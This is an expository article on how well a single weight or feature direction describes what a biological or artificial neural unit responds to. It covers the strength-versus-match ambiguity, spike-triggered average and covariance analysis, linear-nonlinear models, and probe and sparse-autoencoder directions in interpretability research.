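# Does a single feature direction reveal what a neural network unit responds to?

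## What a unit's response measures

A neural network, in a brain or in a computer, consists of many elements that each give one number for every input. For a neuron in the visual cortex, the number is a firing rate. For an artificial neuron, it is an activation, which the neuron computes by multiplying each of its inputs by a weight, adding the products and applying a simple function to the sum. The word *unit* covers both kinds of neuron, as well as two tools that researchers attach to a network, the probe and the sparse autoencoder, whose outputs are also one number per input.

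Researchers often describe a unit by a single direction, which is a list of weights, one for each component of the input. They then take a large response as a sign that the input points in a similar direction. This inference is unreliable because a response can also be large when the input's values are large.

Neuroscientists faced this problem first. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recount how early physiologists pictured the single neuron as a feature detector, mostly silent until a stimulus resembles its preferred pattern. For a simple cell in the primary visual cortex (V1), that pattern is a small patch of stripes with a particular orientation, width and position. Neuroscientists later turned to the information that many neurons carry jointly. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic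 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode a task's variables from the population without the individually selective neurons. In their view, interpretability, the study of how trained artificial networks work internally, has followed a remarkably similar path. Researchers found units in image networks that detected objects, and then found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

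This likeness arises because researchers in both fields face much the same problem. They have numbers from a great many units and want to state in words what each number stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) treats this as one challenge common to artificial and biological intelligence. Researchers can read the weights of an artificial network directly, but a neuroscientist usually has to estimate a direction from recordings, often with a linear-nonlinear model. *Feature selection in simple neurons* (Famulare, 2009) describes this model as one or more linear filters followed by a nonlinear function.

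### Strength and match

Call the input with which one tests a unit the *stimulus*, and write it as a vector x. Its components may be the pixel values of an image or the activity of a layer inside a network. In the simplest unit the *response* is a weighted sum,

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where w holds the unit's weights. Up to a constant factor this is the *projection* of x onto w, that is, how far x reaches along the direction of w. A standard identity splits the sum into three factors:

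w·x = |w| |x| cos θ.

Here |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. The factor |w| is the same for every stimulus, so it only sets the scale. Stimuli differ in |x|, their *strength*, and cos θ, their *match* to the direction of w. Match is 1 when a stimulus points along w, 0 when it is perpendicular to w, and −1 when it points the opposite way.

Take a unit with w = (1, 0) and three stimuli:

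| Stimulus | Strength | Match | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 6) | 6.32 | 0.32 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stimulus (2, 6) points 72 degrees away from w, but it is more than three times as long as (2, 0), so both produce a response of 2. An observer who sees only the response cannot tell them apart. The stimulus (1, 0) points exactly along w but is weak, so it produces half the response of (2, 6). Sorting stimuli by response therefore does not sort them by how closely they match the direction of w.

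For an image, strength is roughly contrast. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) note that it is easy to construct a high-contrast pattern with no orientation that activates a linear filter as much as a medium-contrast pattern with an orientation. They add that experimenters tend to miss this ambiguity because they probe neurons with oriented gratings (regular stripes) rather than a wider range of images. A theoretical neuroscience paper, *Mean-Field Analysis of Orientation Selectivity in Inhibition-Dominated Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014), had already used "stimulus strength" in this sense, to mean the length of the stimulus vector. In its example of a moving dot of light, the dot's direction of travel gives the vector's direction, and its speed can give the length. A neuron with linear tuning adds to its baseline firing rate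 a term proportional to strength times the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, so it fires equally for a dot that moves in its preferred direction and for one that moves twice as fast at 60 degrees to it.

A unit may then apply a function to the weighted sum. ReLU, which is very common in artificial networks, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Two stimuli with the same sum still get the same response, so they lie on the same iso-response surface, the set of stimuli to which a unit responds equally.

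### Input space and activation space

Everything above depends on which space the direction lies in. A unit in the first layer of an image network has one weight per pixel, so its direction lies in *input space* and one can display it as a picture. A direction at layer 20 of a language model lies in *activation space*, where each axis is the activity of one element of that layer.

If f(x) is the activity that a text or image x produces at layer 20, the readout is w·f(x). This is linear in f(x) but not in x, because the twenty layers that compute f include nonlinear steps. Doubling the contrast of an image doubles the response of a linear first-layer unit, but no such rule holds at layer 20. Strength there means the length of f(x), not the contrast of the image or the length of the text. Match means the angle between w and f(x), which need not correspond to any likeness a person could see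 between two inputs. The claim that a deep unit "prefers strong stimuli" is therefore ambiguous until one specifies whether strength is measured in x or in f(x).

### Properties as directions

Why expect a direction at such a depth to mean anything? The usual ground is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, break into two parts. One can decompose a network's activity into features that are intelligible independently of each other, and each feature has its own direction. If features with directions d₁, d₂, … are present with values a₁, a₂, …, the activity of the layer is

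h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from features to activity is linear. In a well-known example from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

Researchers use the word *feature* in several ways. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively adopt one, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists other uses, including single neurons, linear directions and the components of a circuit. The term *feature direction* is narrower and refers to a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input.

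Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether such directions add. They generated images of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, and passed each through an image network. The sum of the network's activity for the first two images approximated its activity for the third. Over ten further examples, the effect was significant in activation space (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in pixel space (p ≈ 0.88), where adding two pictures gives a blurred mixture. This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small. The score was cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the experiment tested only the direction of the sum, not its size. Klindt and colleagues also offer a proof that the whole mapping from properties of the world to network activity is linear, but it assumes, among other things, that this mapping is invertible.

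If all feature directions were perpendicular, reading one of them would be simple. With directions of length one, projecting h onto dᵢ gives

dᵢ·h = aᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ), with the sum over all other features j,

and the sum vanishes when the directions are perpendicular. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, and a network presumably needs many more features than that. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks get round the limit with directions that are only almost perpendicular, of which a high-dimensional space holds a number exponential in n. The price is interference, since each active feature then looks like a slight activation of others. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can afford this when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features seldom collide and a nonlinear function can filter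 out small errors.

They demonstrated the effect in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. A feature present at a value of 3.2 therefore produces the same readout on its neighbour's direction as the neighbour itself would produce at a value of 1. This is another form of the confusion between strength and match in the table above. They say it is very unclear how far these results carry over to large networks.

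*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard interpretation of a projection: if a layer's activity projects strongly onto a "furriness" direction, the model is representing the input as strongly involving furriness. The paper also warns against always reading the projection's magnitude as the amount of furriness in the input.

Some findings do not fit the hypothesis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that at layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activity for ages, temperatures, days and colours traces smooth geometric shapes rather than isolated directions. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, encode its tokens by magnitude rather than direction. This second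 finding is a greater problem for anyone who wants to set strength aside, because a measure of match alone would discard the information that magnitude carries.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small model, often a linear classifier, that a researcher trains to predict a known property of the input from a layer's activity. Its weights form a direction, and its output is a unit in the sense used above. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer.

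Neuroscientists have their own argument for keeping the probe linear. If a linear readout can extract a property from a brain area, downstream areas would need little further computation to use it. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) urges caution here, because real neurons probably read from only a few of their neighbours, and nonlinearly. Decoding a property from a brain area also doesn't show that the brain uses it. Hu and colleagues note that an object's category can be decoded from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

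A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer under study. It is trained without labels to reproduce its input, the activity h, while keeping most of its hidden elements at zero. Each hidden element, called a *latent*, has an encoder direction that is applied to h and a decoder direction that is added to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's activation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains that decoder directions have length one by convention, so the activation alone determines how much the latent adds.

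The method comes from neuroscience. As *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) recounts, Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that *sparse coding*, in which a few active neurons out of many represent each image, can explain the receptive fields of simple cells. Sparse coding searches for the best set of active elements for every input. An SAE replaces this search with a single pass through its encoder, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the resulting code may be suboptimal. A latent's activation is therefore an estimate of how much of a feature is present, and it can be wrong even where the linear representation hypothesis holds. SAEs need no labels, but *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that they often do worse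 than plain linear baselines.

### Three questions about a unit

The question of what a unit responds to can mean which stimulus activates it most, which stimuli activate it at all, or which property of the world it tracks. A single feature direction is much more useful for answering some of these questions than others.

Among stimuli of equal strength, a linear unit responds most to the one that points along w. If strength is not fixed, no stimulus produces a maximum response, because a stronger one in the same direction always produces a larger response.

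The set of stimuli that drive the unit depends on a threshold. Paiton and colleagues, for example, counted which of 100,000 natural image patches brought a unit to at least half of its maximum response. With w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 1, the set includes the stimulus (1, 100), whose match with w is only 0.01. Field and Vilanker argue in *Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity in the tuning of V1 neurons* that how fast a response falls off around the best stimulus is unrelated to which stimulus is best, so two units can have the same best stimulus and differ widely in what else excites them.

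For some neurons, the set of images that elicit a response has hardly any clear boundary. Karantzas and colleagues trained models on recordings from V1 and from V4, a later visual area, of macaque monkeys, and used them to predict the responses of 648 neurons to 1.2 million natural images. The neurons ranged continuously from those that responded strongly to a few images to those that responded in a graded way to most images. Many in the graded group had a raised baseline rate, which one kind of feature increased and a different kind decreased, so a picture of the most exciting stimulus doesn't show what lowers the neuron's rate.

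People usually want to know which property a unit tracks, and that is the furthest from the weights. A short description of the property is sometimes adequate. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of single neurons in monkey visual cortex, concludes that the selectivity of most of them can be put into words, such as an eye-like shape in V4 or an orientation in V1. In other cases the label goes beyond the evidence, as with the latent in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026).

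What a unit's response measures also depends on the stimuli. Suppose a linear unit's direction is a horizontal edge. Across photographs that vary widely in contrast but little in orientation, its response will mostly follow contrast. If the photographs have equal contrast and vary in orientation, the same unit's response will follow orientation.

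## Fitting linear and linear-nonlinear models to a unit

An experiment on a neuron yields a list of stimuli and the number of spikes that followed each one, and the neuron's direction has to come from those alone. The linear-nonlinear (LN) model makes this possible by assuming that the response depends on the stimulus x only through one weighted sum,

r(x) = N(w·x),

where w is the unit's *filter* and N is a function of a single number. N can include a threshold, below which the neuron stays silent, and a ceiling on its firing rate. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, calls w·x the generator signal. If one filter is not enough, the model takes several, k₁ to kₘ, and N becomes a function of all m projections.

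Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, describe how to fit such models. Their model adds a stage that emits spikes at random at the rate r. They point out that researchers often leave this stage unstated, even though the analysis relies on its assumption that a spike depends on the recent stimulus and not on when the neuron last fired.

In these experiments, the stimulus lies in input space. Its components are the intensities of a set of pixels over a short stretch of recent time, measured as deviations from the mean, so they average zero and can be negative. The simulations by Schwartz and colleagues use 8 pixels and 6 time steps, which gives 48 components. A colour display with only 256 pixels, three colours and 15 time steps has 11,520.

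### The response-weighted average

The experimenter shows random stimuli, multiplies each one by the response that followed, adds up the results and divides by the total response:

a = Σ rₜxₜ / Σ rₜ.

If the responses are spike counts, a is the average stimulus that preceded a spike. Neuroscientists therefore call it the *spike-triggered average*, or STA.

Suppose the stimuli are white Gaussian, meaning each component is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit's response is r = max(0, x₁). Stimuli with a negative x₁ get no weight, so the weighted average of x₁ is positive (1.25). The other components don't affect the response and are negative as often as positive, so they average to 0. The weighted average is therefore a = (1.25, 0, …, 0), which points along x₁, the same direction as the unit's filter.

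Chichilnisky gives a geometric proof that this works for other choices of N. Suppose that any two stimuli of equal length are equally likely. Every stimulus s has a mirror image s* across the line through w, and s* has the same length as s, so it is equally likely. The two have the same projection onto w, so the unit responds to them equally and they enter the average with equal weight. Their sum s + s* lies along w, because the parts perpendicular to w cancel. The average consists of such pairs, so it lies along w too.

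The argument needs a spherically symmetric stimulus distribution, in which the probability of a stimulus depends only on its length. It also needs an N for which the pairs do not add up to zero, which means that the mean of the stimuli that drive the unit must differ from the mean of all the stimuli.

White-noise stimuli vary little in strength. A white Gaussian stimulus with 48 components has a length of about 6.9, which varies by only about 10% from one stimulus to the next. Its match with any given filter rarely exceeds 0.3. The neuron's responses therefore vary mostly because the match varies within a narrow range. The experimenter almost never shows the neuron anything that resembles w. Saying that the neuron would respond best to w, or predicting its response to a stimulus twice as strong, therefore requires extrapolating with the model.

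### The output nonlinearity

Once a is known, estimating N is simple. Chichilnisky computes a·x for every stimulus, groups stimuli with similar values, and takes the average spike count in each group. Plotting these averages against a·x gives the curve N. Using separate stretches of the recording to estimate w and N is sometimes important, since fitting both to the same noise can bias the curve.

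Schwartz and colleagues reach the same curve from Bayes' rule,

P(spike | x) = P(spike) P(x | spike) / P(x).

One makes a histogram of the projections of all stimuli onto the feature direction and another of the projections of those that elicited spikes, then divides the second by the first. If 2% of all stimuli but 10% of spike-eliciting stimuli fall in a bin, the neuron fires at five times its average rate for stimuli in that bin. The resulting curve can have any shape, even one with jumps, as long as the mean projection of the spike-eliciting stimuli differs from that of all stimuli.

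The length of the fitted filter has no meaning by itself. As Chichilnisky notes, one could double w and halve the sensitivity of N to its input without changing a single prediction. Gain, the amount by which the response grows for a given change in the stimulus, is therefore a property of w and N together. For retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the eye's output to the brain, he finds that a scaled cumulative normal curve usually fits very well:

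N(g) = α C(βg + γ).

Here C rises smoothly from 0 to 1, α is the maximum firing rate, β is the sensitivity to the generator signal g, and γ is the drive when there is no net stimulation. A negative γ acts like a threshold that the stimulus must exceed.

A unit's direction does not specify its nonlinearity. For example, the units r = max(0, x₁) and r = max(0, x₁ − 2) both have the direction (1, 0, …, 0), and for white Gaussian stimuli the response-weighted average stimulus of each lies along it. But the first unit responds to half of all stimuli and the second to about 2.3% of them.

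### Several filters and the covariance

Now let r = x₁². The unit responds equally to a stimulus and to its negative, so their contributions cancel and the response-weighted average is zero, however long the experiment lasts. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the unit's response does not depend on the stimuli.

The filter can still be found from the variance of the weighted stimuli, which is largest along the filter. Weighting by x₁² emphasises stimuli that lie far from zero on either side along x₁, the filter's direction. The weighted variance along x₁ is the mean of x₁⁴ divided by the mean of x₁², which is 3/1 = 3 for a standard normal distribution. Along any perpendicular direction x₂, it is the mean of x₂²x₁² divided by the mean of x₁², which is 1 because x₁ and x₂ are independent.

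*Spike-triggered covariance*, or STC, looks for such directions without knowing them in advance. It computes the covariance matrix of the spike-eliciting stimuli,

Ĉ = Σ (xₙ − a)(xₙ − a)ᵀ / (n_spikes − 1), with one term for every spike,

and finds its eigenvectors, the perpendicular axes along which the cloud of stimuli is stretched or squeezed. The matching eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. An eigenvalue above that of the full stimulus set marks a direction that excites the unit whichever sign the stimulus has. One below it usually marks a suppressive direction, along which a large component of either sign makes a spike less likely. Schwartz, Chichilnisky and Simoncelli (2002), in *Characterizing neural gain control using spike-triggered covariance*, turned to this method because averaging misses gain control, the adjustment of a neuron's sensitivity by other signals.

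A rectified unit such as max(0, x₁) also changes the variance along its own filter, in this case to 0.43. To separate the two effects, Schwartz and colleagues (2006) remove every stimulus's component along the average before looking for axes in what remains.

Their simulated complex cell is the standard case with two filters. A complex cell is a V1 neuron that responds to stripes of a particular orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. The usual description, the energy model, squares and adds the outputs of two filters:

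r = (k₁·x)² + (k₂·x)².

With 50,000 stimuli and 4,298 spikes, the average showed no structure, but two eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors spanned the same plane as k₁ and k₂.

The recovered axes need not have been k₁ and k₂. If the two filters are perpendicular and of equal length, the weighted variance is 2 in every direction in their plane, so no pair of axes there fits the data better than another. Schwartz and colleagues stress that, in general, the method recovers a *subspace*, the set of all weighted sums of the filters, and that many different sets of filters within it predict exactly the same responses.

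One of their simulations shows that a single direction can seriously misrepresent what a unit responds to. They built a unit from four filters with different orientations, set each filter's negative outputs to zero, squared the positive ones and added the results. The response-weighted average was the average of the four filters, which looked like a spot with a surround and had no orientation, although every filter had one.

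With limited data, eigenvalues vary by chance even along directions the unit ignores. To decide which axes are real, Schwartz and colleagues shift the spike train in time against the stimuli, which breaks the link between them, and repeat the analysis 1,000 times to find how large or small an eigenvalue can be by chance. If an eigenvalue from the original data lies outside the 95% range, they accept its axis, remove it and test the remaining axes again. The resulting count is a lower bound, because a weak filter can be indistinguishable from noise and some nonlinearities change neither the mean nor the variance.

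For large samples, the error in the estimated filter, measured as its angle from the true filter, is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of stimulus components and n is the number of spikes. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many spikes. Schwartz and colleagues report that a good characterisation in V1 typically took at least 100 spikes per component. At that rate, their 48-component stimuli would require at least 4,800 spikes, and Chichilnisky's small colour display would require over a million.

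### When the stimuli bias the direction

Many experiments use stimuli without spherical symmetry, which can bias the fitted direction, and more data does not reduce this bias. Suppose each stimulus lights or darkens one of two pixels, so the stimuli are (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives. The unit has w = (2, 1), squares positive weighted sums and sets negative ones to zero. It responds with 4 to the first stimulus, 1 to the second and 0 to the negatives. The response-weighted average of the stimuli points along (4, 1), 14 degrees from the horizontal axis, while w lies 27 degrees from it. Schwartz and colleagues found this bias towards an axis in a simulation with ten components and an S-shaped N. When the components were drawn uniformly from a fixed range, the bias was towards a corner of the stimulus space instead. Both biases depend on N. Without the squaring, the responses in the example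 would be 2 and 1, and the average would point along w.

Correlated stimuli cause a different error. Let x₁ and x₂ be Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph might be, and let r = max(0, x₁), so that w = (1, 0). The response does not depend on x₂, but for a given x₁, the average x₂ is 0.8x₁, so stimuli that drive the unit tend to have positive values of both. Their average points along (1, 0.8), 39 degrees away from w.

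Here the error is correctable. For Gaussian stimuli with covariance matrix C, the average is proportional to Cw, and multiplying by the inverse of C restores the filter:

C = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1], C⁻¹ = (1/0.36) [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1], C⁻¹(1, 0.8)ᵀ = (1, 0)ᵀ.

The negative entries subtract from x₂ the part that x₁ already accounts for. The uncorrected vector (1, 0.8) is still useful because it describes what the stimuli look like when the unit responds. In the next section's terms, it is a pattern and w is a filter.

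The correction amplifies errors in the average along directions in which the stimuli vary little. These stimuli have a variance of 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), so the inverse multiplies any error by 0.56 along the first direction and by 5 along the second. With photographs, the correction amplifies errors in fine detail, because photographs contain little of it compared with broad areas of light and dark. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment on cat V1 in which the researchers corrected only the coarser spatial frequencies, to avoid amplifying noise in the finest ones. Their choice of cut-off affected which frequencies the neurons seemed to prefer.

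The inverse covariance removes correlations between pairs of pixels but leaves other structure in place, so natural images remain non-Gaussian. This is especially a problem for covariance analysis, because its guarantee requires Gaussian stimuli, a stricter condition than spherical symmetry. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a unit with two suppressive filters and tested it with stimuli whose pixels were either light or dark. The analysis found four suppressive filters. They recommend recording from the same neuron with Gaussian stimuli as a control. This is good advice, but neurons deep in the visual system respond poorly to noise, which is one reason experimenters use natural images.

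### How the models do on real neurons

Carandini and colleagues fit the models to one set of stimuli and judged them by how well they predicted the responses to another. A direction alone cannot be tested this way because it does not specify a firing rate for any stimulus.

The retina gave the best result. For one ganglion cell from a guinea pig, 100 seconds of flickering light at a fixed, low contrast were enough to fit a filter and an output curve. On a new flicker sequence of the same contrast, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in the firing rate. At a higher contrast, however, the cell's filter becomes less sensitive and sums light over a shorter time, so a model of its responses at several contrasts needs a filter for each. In these neurons, contrast therefore changes the direction itself, as well as the size of the projection onto it. Contrast changes constantly in a natural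 scene.

The next stage, the lateral geniculate nucleus, relays signals from the retina to the cortex. A fixed filter predicted when, but not how strongly, its neurons would respond to clips from Disney's *Tarzan* and to films from a camera on a cat's head. A model that adjusted the filter to local brightness and contrast predicted the responses better, although the researchers fitted only two numbers to the films for each model.

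In V1, a simple cell's filter accurately predicts its best orientation and stripe width but overestimates how well the cell responds to other stripes. Adding a threshold removes much of that error. In a study that showed ferrets 500 photographs, the predictions of a filter with no output curve correlated at 0.73 with the responses of the best-predicted simple cell, accounting for about 53% of the variance. Tolhurst, who wrote that part of the review, took this as a sign that nonlinearities change the size of a simple cell's responses but not the basic feature that triggers them.

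Complex cells were harder to fit. Covariance analysis found two filters in most cat complex cells, much as the energy model predicts, and additional excitatory and suppressive filters in some monkey complex cells. In the cat experiments, the two-filter model consistently predicted responses to natural images better than the average did, but for most cells its score was far below the best possible.

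That best score is below 100% because neurons respond differently to repeats of the same stimulus. Researchers estimate this variability from the repeats and calculate the *explainable variance*, the part of the response that a perfect model could predict. In 2005, the best model of V1 during simulated natural vision predicted about 40% of the explainable variance. This model was already more flexible than a single filter with an output curve, since it used the energy in many orientations and spatial frequencies. A similar model predicted about 10% in V4. Newer models may do better, but researchers can still use the same measure to estimate how much of a unit's behaviour a proposed description leaves out, which they can't learn from a direction alone.

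Poor predictions have several possible causes, including too little data. Victor, Mechler and colleagues (2005), in *Responses of V1 Neurons to Two-Dimensional Hermite Functions*, tested whether the LN model fails only on natural scenes or more generally. Hermite functions are small patterns that fade towards their edges. One set, the Cartesian, looks like gratings and checkerboards, and the other, the polar, looks like rings and dartboards. The two sets differ in form but match in spatial extent, spatial frequency content and contrast energy, which is the square of stimulus strength.

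Each set is also an orthonormal basis, meaning that its patterns b₁, b₂, … are perpendicular, have length one and can be combined into any other pattern. For a purely linear unit,

Σ (w·bᵢ) bᵢ = w

for every such basis, so both sets have to yield the same filter. Victor and colleagues recorded from 63 units in cats and monkeys, of which 51 responded to the patterns. In 37 of the 51, the two sets gave significantly different results. The overall size of the response differed in 21 units and the apparent shape of the receptive field in 28, so 12 units showed both differences. They occurred in simple and complex cells and in all the layers of the cortex.

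Such a difference does not by itself refute an LN model. The unit with w = (2, 1) and a squaring output has only one filter, yet its estimated direction is 14 degrees from the horizontal when tested with single pixels and 39 degrees when those stimuli are turned by 45 degrees. But Victor and colleagues argue from the mathematical properties of the Hermite functions that simple feedforward nonlinearities, and many versions of the energy model, cannot explain their results. They infer nonlinear effects that spread across both space and spatial frequency, which is hard to reconcile with Tolhurst's more reassuring view. If more than half of the responsive units change their apparent shape with the test patterns, at unchanged strength, a picture of the receptive field partly describes the patterns used to produce it.

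The assumption about spike timing can also fail. *What causes a neuron to spike?* applies the average and the covariance to a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that accumulates input, gradually loses it, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The model's computation is known exactly, but the standard methods do not recover it. Correcting the analysis required selecting isolated spikes and accounting for the silence before them. Schwartz and colleagues add that the pause after each spike can appear as a suppressive filter, which a reader could easily mistake for a property of the stimulus.

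### Artificial units and local filters

An artificial unit has no spike noise, and one can test it as often as one likes. Whether an LN model is needed depends on the space in which one describes the unit. Relative to the layer that feeds it, an ordinary artificial neuron computes

r = max(0, w·h + b),

where h is the activity of that layer and b is a constant called the bias. This already is an LN model with one filter, and one can read w and the threshold −b from the network. The same holds for a sparse autoencoder latent with a ReLU, whose encoder direction is w.

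Fitting is useful when one describes the unit in terms of something earlier than its direct inputs, such as the pixels or an earlier layer. Schwartz and colleagues allow a similar choice for neurons. The stimulus vector may contain nonlinear functions of the pixels if the response is roughly LN in those terms, though the resulting filter is harder to interpret. For an artificial unit, one records the chosen layer's activity on many inputs, treats each activity vector as a stimulus, and fits the model as before. The components of a layer are usually correlated, so correcting by the inverse covariance matters as much here as it does for photographs. If two components are always equal in the data, one cannot determine from any fit which of them the unit uses. Feeding in Gaussian vectors would resolve this, but the network may never produce such activity.

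Artificial networks offer another route, because one can compute the *gradient* of a unit's response at any input. The gradient ∇r(x) lists how fast the response changes as each component of x changes. For a unit with a single filter,

∇r(x) = N′(w·x) w,

where N′ is the slope of the output curve. It lies along w at every input, and only its length and sign vary. Gradients that point along different lines at different inputs therefore prove that one filter is not enough.

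The unit r = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) adds the outputs of two simpler units. At (2, −1) only the first simpler unit is active, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (−1, 2) the gradient is (0, 1), and at (1, 1) it is (1, 1). Each gradient is a correct *local filter*, meaning that it predicts exactly how the response changes as long as the same simpler units stay active. In a ReLU network, every input has such a filter except at the borders where a unit switches on or off. Changing only the strength of a stimulus can also change the filter. If the second simpler unit has a threshold of 3, so that r = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − 3), the gradient is (1, 0) at (2, 2) and (1, 1) at (4, 4), although the second stimulus is the first at twice the strength. This resembles the retinal cell that needs a new filter at each contrast, but the cause is different because the artificial unit's weights have not changed.

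The gradient and the response-weighted average are closely related. For Gaussian stimuli with mean zero and covariance C, a standard identity known as Stein's lemma states that

E[x r(x)] = C E[∇r(x)],

where E denotes the average over all stimuli. Apart from its scale, the response-weighted average is thus the average local filter, multiplied by C. This explains the three worked cases together. For max(0, x₁), the gradient is either (1, 0) or zero, and the average keeps its direction. For x₁² it is (2x₁, 0), which is as often negative as positive and cancels. With correlated inputs the factor C turns the result away from w, and C⁻¹ removes it.

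If one can compute gradients, one can avoid this cancellation by averaging the matrix ∇r∇rᵀ instead of ∇r, because a gradient and its negative give the same matrix. For r = x₁² with white inputs, the averaged matrix is 4 along x₁ and 0 elsewhere, so it recovers the filter that averaging ∇r does not. The eigenvectors of the averaged matrix with nonzero eigenvalues span all the directions to which the unit is sensitive.

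The two-part unit r = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) also shows that a single direction can predict a unit's response well without being one of its filters. With white Gaussian inputs, the unit's average local filter is (½, ½), so the response-weighted average points along (1, 1). The best possible output curve for the projection onto (1, 1) accounts for 85% of the variance in the response. The unit has no noise, so the missing 15% is due entirely to the model. Someone who saw only the direction would think the unit detects (1, 1), and might conclude that it needs both inputs, although either one is enough to drive it.

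## Reading a direction from a network's activations

Researchers who study a trained network often start from a property, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a photograph shows water, and look for a direction that represents it. The stimulus is then the activity h of one layer, so the directions lie in activation space. Several methods produce such a direction, and they often disagree, even for the same property and data. They disagree partly because of noise, but more importantly because some methods estimate the direction that best extracts the property from the activity, while others estimate the direction in which the activity moves when the property changes.

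### Ways to obtain a direction

An artificial neuron's incoming weights w already give it a direction, so there is no need to estimate one. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, interprets the neuron's weighted sum, w·h + b, as a distance. If the activity h has mean μ, and its variance along an axis v is λ, then its distance from the mean along v, in standard deviations, is |v·(h − μ)|/√λ. This has the form |w·h + b| with w = v/√λ, so on this reading a long weight vector can mean that the activity varies little along v. Trained neurons need not fit this interpretation, but their weights can still depend on how the data are spread.

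Most properties have no neuron of their own, so the researcher collects examples with and without the property and labels them t = 1 and t = −1. The simplest direction is the *difference of means*,

Δ = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activities of the two groups. One can also correct it by the inverse covariance of the activity, as one corrects a spike-triggered average for correlated stimuli:

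w = C⁻¹Δ.

When the two groups have the same number of examples, a least-squares regression of t on h gives this direction, though its length may differ.

A *logistic probe* is a classifier whose weights minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ|w|².

The first term is small when every example lies far on the correct side of the boundary. The second term keeps the weight vector short, and λ sets how strongly.

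A *concept activation vector*, or CAV, is a direction meant to point from examples without a concept towards examples with it. Researchers usually take the weights of a linear classifier, most often a support vector machine, which minimises

Σ max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)) + λ|w|².

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a different formula for the same purpose,

cov(h, t)/var(t),

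which comes from running the regression backwards: it predicts each component of h from the label. For two groups, the result lies along the difference of means. The name "concept activation vector" therefore does not identify an estimator, and a claim based on one is hard to judge without the formula.

For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the activation zᵢ of each latent and the reconstruction ĥ are

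zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(h − c) + bᵢ), ĥ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Here eᵢ is the encoder direction, dᵢ is the decoder direction, bᵢ is a bias and c is a constant vector. A researcher who wants a single feature direction for a latent has to choose between eᵢ and dᵢ.

### Filters and patterns

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues separated two kinds of direction in brain imaging, where each sensor picks up a mixture of many sources. A *filter* is the set of weights that best recovers a signal from the sensors. A *pattern* describes how the signal shows up in the sensors. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply this distinction to network activity. The pattern is the best linear prediction of the activity from the property, and the filter is the best linear prediction of the property from the activity. Apart from their lengths, the two are related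 by

pattern = C × filter, filter = C⁻¹ × pattern,

where C is the covariance of the activity. They coincide when the activity varies equally in every direction, which real activity rarely does.

A two-dimensional example from Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, shows why they differ. The data are

h = y(1, 0) + ε(1, 1),

where y is the signal one wants to read and ε is the size of a *distractor*, a part of the data that varies but contains no information about y. The first component of h is y + ε and the second is ε, so subtracting the second from the first gives y exactly. The filter is therefore (1, −1). It is perpendicular to the distractor and lies 45 degrees from (1, 0), the direction in which the signal moves the data.

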